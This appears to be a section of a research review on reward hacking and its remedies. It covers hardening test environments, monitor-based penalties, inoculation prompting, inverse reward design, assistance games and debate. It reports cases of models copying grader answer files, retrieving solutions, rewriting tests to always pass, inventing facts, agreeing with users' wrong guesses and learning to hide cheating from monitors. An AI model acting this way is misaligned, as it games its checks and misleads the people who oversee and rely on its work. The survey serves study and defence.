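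There is clearer evidence for a narrower kind of spread, from small cheats to serious ones. A forum post, *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, describes 8,993 invented tasks in which cheating would do different amounts of harm. Training a model to cheat on the low-harm tasks raised its rate of cheating on the high-harm ones from 28% to 78%. An AI model wrote the tasks, and human reviewers found that 88% of those meant to allow cheating worked as intended. The instructions in these tasks stated how the model would be scored, and Anthropic's later model misbehaved under the same condition.

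## Ways to bring the score and the goal together

If a program cheats, its designer can close loopholes in the environment or penalise cheating during training. The designer can also have the program treat its score as evidence about the goal, have it learn the goal from a person, or give it an opponent that is rewarded for exposing its mistakes.

### Closing the loopholes

One of the office-like tasks that Thaman used to compare models was to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. OpenAI's o3 looked around the task folder, found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grading software, and copied them. When Thaman removed the folder that held the file, o3 solved the task honestly.

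Changes like this are called *hardening*. Thaman limited which files the model could read, protected the grading process, checked each step and randomised intermediate results. Across the 13 models, the cheating rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed 83.2% of tasks before hardening and 82.8% after it, a difference small enough to be chance. Most models that could no longer cheat apparently did the work instead. Protecting the grading process was the most effective single change, but it cut cheating by 41.5%, compared with 87.7% for all the changes together.

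*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of long programming projects, treats the agent's code as potentially hostile. Its checker rebuilds the program from the source files and runs it under an account that can't read the expected outputs or write to the score file. It shuts down the agent's processes before calculating the score. If the program fails to build, or runs fewer tests than it should, the score is zero. The developers also tested the checker with submissions designed to pass without doing the work.

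Hardening works against cheats that someone has thought of. Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler ones. His detection rules could also miss new kinds, so the true rate of cheating after hardening may be above 0.8%.

### Why checking falls behind

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team argues that for programming agents, checking a solution has become harder than producing one. The team's reasons are that people often can't state everything they want until they see an answer that lacks it, and that a model in training learns to exploit whatever the checks leave out. A check that guides one model well can therefore fail with a stronger one.

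A good check has to be easy to run constantly, reflect what the user wants and remain hard to fool when a model is trained to pass it. The Qwen team find that most methods manage only two of these. Software tests are easy to run and fairly hard to fool but cover little of what people want. AI judges are easy to run and cover more, but models learn to fool them. Human experts can judge what people want and are hard to fool, but they are too slow for training.

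Hardening fell short when the team trained a model to fix real bugs from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They had already deleted the later project history, which could reveal the fix, and cut off the internet for tasks that didn't need it. Tampering with the tests no longer helped, since attempts that did so passed 47% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. But in 4% of attempts the model retrieved a copy of the solution, and 72% of those passed.

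The researchers responded with a monitor that reviewed each attempt's commands, files and network use and deducted points for suspicious patterns. During training, an AI reviewer examined samples of the model's work and added new tricks to the list. The table gives average results on three programming benchmarks.

| Tasks passed | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Using a shortcut on the list | 28.6% | 0.6% |
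| Without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell, so anyone looking only at that figure would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the same monitor was used to train the model and to count the cheating. Any shortcut the monitor didn't detect would have counted as honest work.

### Penalties for cheating

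Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested penalties more systematically in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the function that ran the tests. The model earned 0.5 points for code that ran and another 3 for passing the tests. Without a monitor, it learned to cheat in all ten training runs.

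A monitor doesn't have to be perfect to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose it catches 90% of cheats and takes away 3 points each time. A cheat then earns 0.5 if the monitor catches it and 3.5 if not, for an average of

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

The model solves roughly 35% of the problems, and the monitor sometimes penalises honest work by mistake, so an honest attempt scores about 1.25 on average. This is still higher than the average score for cheating.

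This calculation assumes that the monitor's mistakes are random. When Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with random mistakes, even those that were right only 70% or 90% of the time worked at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. Real monitors make systematic mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. Earlier research also found that penalising a model's visible reasoning can teach it to hide its cheating rather than stop. Most runs still ended in cheating when simple penalties came from an AI judge or from a *probe*, a small program that reads the model's internal activity.

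A more capable judge was more reliable during training, although all the judges had looked about equally good beforehand. Setting the monitor to flag more answers also helped, despite the extra false alarms. With probes, dropping suspicious answers from training was safer than penalising them. Even without a monitor, using easier problems reduced the number of runs with cheating from all ten to six.

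The researchers then applied these changes to two other tasks. In a medical chat, the model could earn points by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. The improved monitors reduced this agreement to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing task that rewarded detail, the model learned to invent facts. An improved judge cut the rate of invented facts by 86 percentage points, but an improved probe cut it by only 9, because the probe missed most of the inventions that appeared during training.

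*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) offers an explanation of why easier problems help. Wu and Tang let two small models rewrite the tests that checked their answers. At first the models' wrong answers failed even the rewritten tests, so cheating earned little reward and the models turned to solving problems honestly. But they could solve few of the problems, and they soon went back to cheating with tests that always passed. On an easier set, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still returned to cheating. A designer can therefore combine solvable problems, which make honesty more attractive, with penalties for cheating.

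### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds an instruction during training that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, then removes it when the model goes into use. Anthropic's researchers did this when they gave their model permission to cheat.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate the idea with a model trained on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. If the training examples begin with "You always speak in Spanish", it learns to use capitals but still answers in English when that instruction is absent. The researchers suggest this happens because training changes a model to make the examples more likely. Since the instruction already makes Spanish likely, the examples put little pressure on the model to use Spanish in general.

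Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to reward hacking. They trained a model on programming answers that passed the visible test by writing its expected result into the code. When the training instructions asked for code that would work only on that test, the model later cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same answers without that request. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training, even though every training example was a cheat.

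Inoculation prompting can greatly reduce wider misconduct. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong instruction cut the rate of misconduct from about 7% to 0.3% or less in three models. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced Anthropic's result with reinforcement learning on an open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B. Models that learned to cheat with permission behaved about as well on other tests as models that never learned to cheat. An earlier attempt by another group had found no measurable benefit.

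Inoculation is less reliable at preventing the cheating itself. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks they could cheat on. With no repair, the cheating rate reached 49.8%. With inoculation it ranged from 23.3% to 45.1%, depending on the instructions in the test, and the 23.3% result had a standard deviation of 17.4 points. Results also varied in earlier trials in the programming environment that Wong and colleagues used, where some runs had almost no cheating and others were full of it.

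*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that inoculation can hide bad behaviour without removing it. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give confident wrong answers to trivia questions. An instruction in the training examples described it as a model that gets trivia wrong but is otherwise truthful and helpful. The model looked well behaved without that instruction. When the researchers restored it and asked unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if it had trained on another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. In the first case, an instruction to give *right* answers could also trigger misaligned answers. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, so the 11.6% figure is probably more relevant to it.

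*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the instructions that best revive the behaviour put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trains the model further, showing it the old instruction again and trying to teach it to answer as it would without that instruction.

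Riché and Warncke (2026) raise a different doubt in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. A model that learns a habit under one instruction may show less of it under any other, so some of the apparent benefit could come simply from changing the instruction. Wichers and colleagues had partly tested for this and found that instructions unrelated to cheating, such as one forbidding a particular programming language, worked much worse than instructions to cheat. The instruction's content therefore matters, but not every study checks how much.

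Inoculation also can't supply good behaviour that the training examples lack. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that models inoculated against agreeing with users' false claims rarely went on to correct them. Developers also have to know in advance which behaviour to name. Jose and Stastny tried to avoid relying on instructions by first training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, but after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse in other ways than a model that had never seen the documents.

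### Reading the score as evidence

All these repairs leave the program trying to maximise its score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a program should treat the score its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted. In their example, a robot must reach a target on a grid of dirt, grass and lava. Its designer wants it to get there quickly while avoiding grass and lava, but she tests her score only on maps without lava, so the score doesn't account for it.

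As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the method assumes that a designer tends to choose a score that leads to good behaviour in the places the designer had in mind. In symbols,

P(written score | goal) ∝ exp(β × G)

Here G is how well the robot would do, judged by that goal, if it followed the written score on Alice's test maps, and β is how good a designer she is. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work out which goals are likely, given the score she wrote.

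If Alice liked having robots on her grass, a penalty for grass would have led to bad results on her maps, so that goal becomes unlikely. But none of her test maps contained lava, so two goals that disagree only about lava have the same G. Her score is equally likely under both, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

Now suppose the robot meets lava. Each step costs 1 point. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses two lava squares, and the long route takes 8 steps and avoids the lava. The robot treats three possible values for a lava square as equally likely.

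| Value of a lava square | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | +16 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| −10 | −24 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |

A robot that follows the written score, in which lava counts for nothing, takes the short route, and so does one that maximises the average. The uncertainty helps only if the robot is also cautious and compares the worst case for each route. It then goes round, because the worst case is −8 that way and −24 on the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined the inference with this kind of cautious planning, and their robot avoided the lava, even when it had no label for lava and had to work from raw observations.

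The same caution would make the robot avoid harmless new surfaces, such as a carpet. The method also assumes that the designer's score led to good behaviour in testing. In CoastRunners, a program that made this assumption about its training course would infer that the designer wanted the boat to go in circles. Inverse reward design can therefore help in situations the designer never considered, but not when the score was wrong from the start.

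### Not knowing the goal

In an *assistance game*, the designer doesn't write down the goal at all. A person and an AI assistant act in the same environment. At the start, the game draws a goal, θ, at random from a known distribution and shows it only to the person. After each pair of moves, both players receive the same reward,

R(position, person's move, assistant's move; θ)

and both try to maximise its total. The assistant can't profit from defeating the person's goal, because its score is the person's score. To do well, it has to work out θ from what the person does.

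Suppose a person is building either a stone house or a wooden one, and the assistant thinks both equally likely. A block of the right material earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, because someone has to remove it. If the assistant places a stone block immediately, it can expect 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so it does better to wait. Then the person places a stone block. People building stone houses do this 90% of the time, and people building wooden ones do it 20% of the time, for the foundations. The probability of a stone house rises to

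0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82

and the expected result of adding a stone block becomes 0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × 3, or about 0.27. The assistant now helps. It waited at first because waiting earned more, and nobody had to write a separate rule about caution.

Real tasks have far more possible goals, which long made these games too hard to solve except in tiny examples. *AssistanceZero* (2025) tackled one with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which the assistant helps a person put up a building in a world like the video game Minecraft. The assistant isn't given the goal or the person's next move, so the method adapts the AlphaZero loop by training a neural network to predict the person's moves and the reward. The search then uses those predictions to plan. The assistant outperformed ones trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without search, and people who built with it needed fewer actions.

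The designer still has to specify which goals the assistant treats as possible and how it expects people to behave when they pursue them. The assistant can't learn a goal that is missing from its distribution of possible goals, and it will draw the wrong conclusion from a person's mistake if its model of people doesn't allow for mistakes. A building is an easy goal to represent as a pattern of blocks, but nobody has a comparable list of everything a person might want from an assistant that handles their email.

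### Making honest play win

The remaining approach turns checking into a game. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who wins. The judge may be unable to solve the problem, but each debater gains by exposing the other's errors.

Suppose one debater gives a false total for 1,024 receipts, and the judge has time to check only one. The honest debater asks for the subtotal of each half. Since the total is wrong, either the subtotals don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one of them is wrong. The honest debater picks a half with a wrong subtotal and asks again. After ten rounds, one receipt is left, and the judge checks it.

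Many hard problems break down in this way. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), if the number of rounds can grow as a power of the problem's size, debate can certify answers to exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE. This class is thought to be far larger than the class of problems whose solutions a judge could check directly, and the result was part of the original argument for debate.

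Most real arguments don't divide neatly into parts. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many plausible parts that the honest one knows there is a mistake but can't find it. In *prover–estimator debate*, one player breaks up the claim and the other only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem, with a stronger guarantee that honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Both protocols need the answer to be stable, meaning that tiny changes in those estimates don't change it.

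Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes three studies from 2023 and 2024 in which both human and AI judges were more accurate with debate. Human judges made many of their errors in consultancy because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, with no opponent to point it out.

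Results from 2026 are less consistent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models, all on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to judge. People corrected their mistakes through debate, but weaker AI judges didn't. This is a problem for training, which needs far more judgments than people can supply. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, so the benefit to AI judges may depend on the task.

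A *prover–verifier game* uses a judge that learns instead of a second debater. In a 2024 experiment, OpenAI researchers trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions to school mathematics problems. They also trained a larger model in two roles. The "helpful" prover earned points when the verifier accepted its correct solutions, and the "sneaky" prover earned points when the verifier accepted its wrong ones. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also checked the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, but they caught fewer of the sneaky prover's mistakes. The method is therefore safe only if a developer can make sure that the model in use is the helpful prover.

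A debate can do harm even when its verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who report only true facts can still choose which ones to present and how to frame them. A patient who hears that 90% of people survive an operation may decide differently from one who hears that 10% die.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that research on debate should focus on learning, because the AI systems have to learn the answers they defend. They also have to learn to debate. A proof that honesty wins applies to players who play well enough, and training may not produce such players. The Go program KataGo, for example, lost to an attacker that amateurs can beat.
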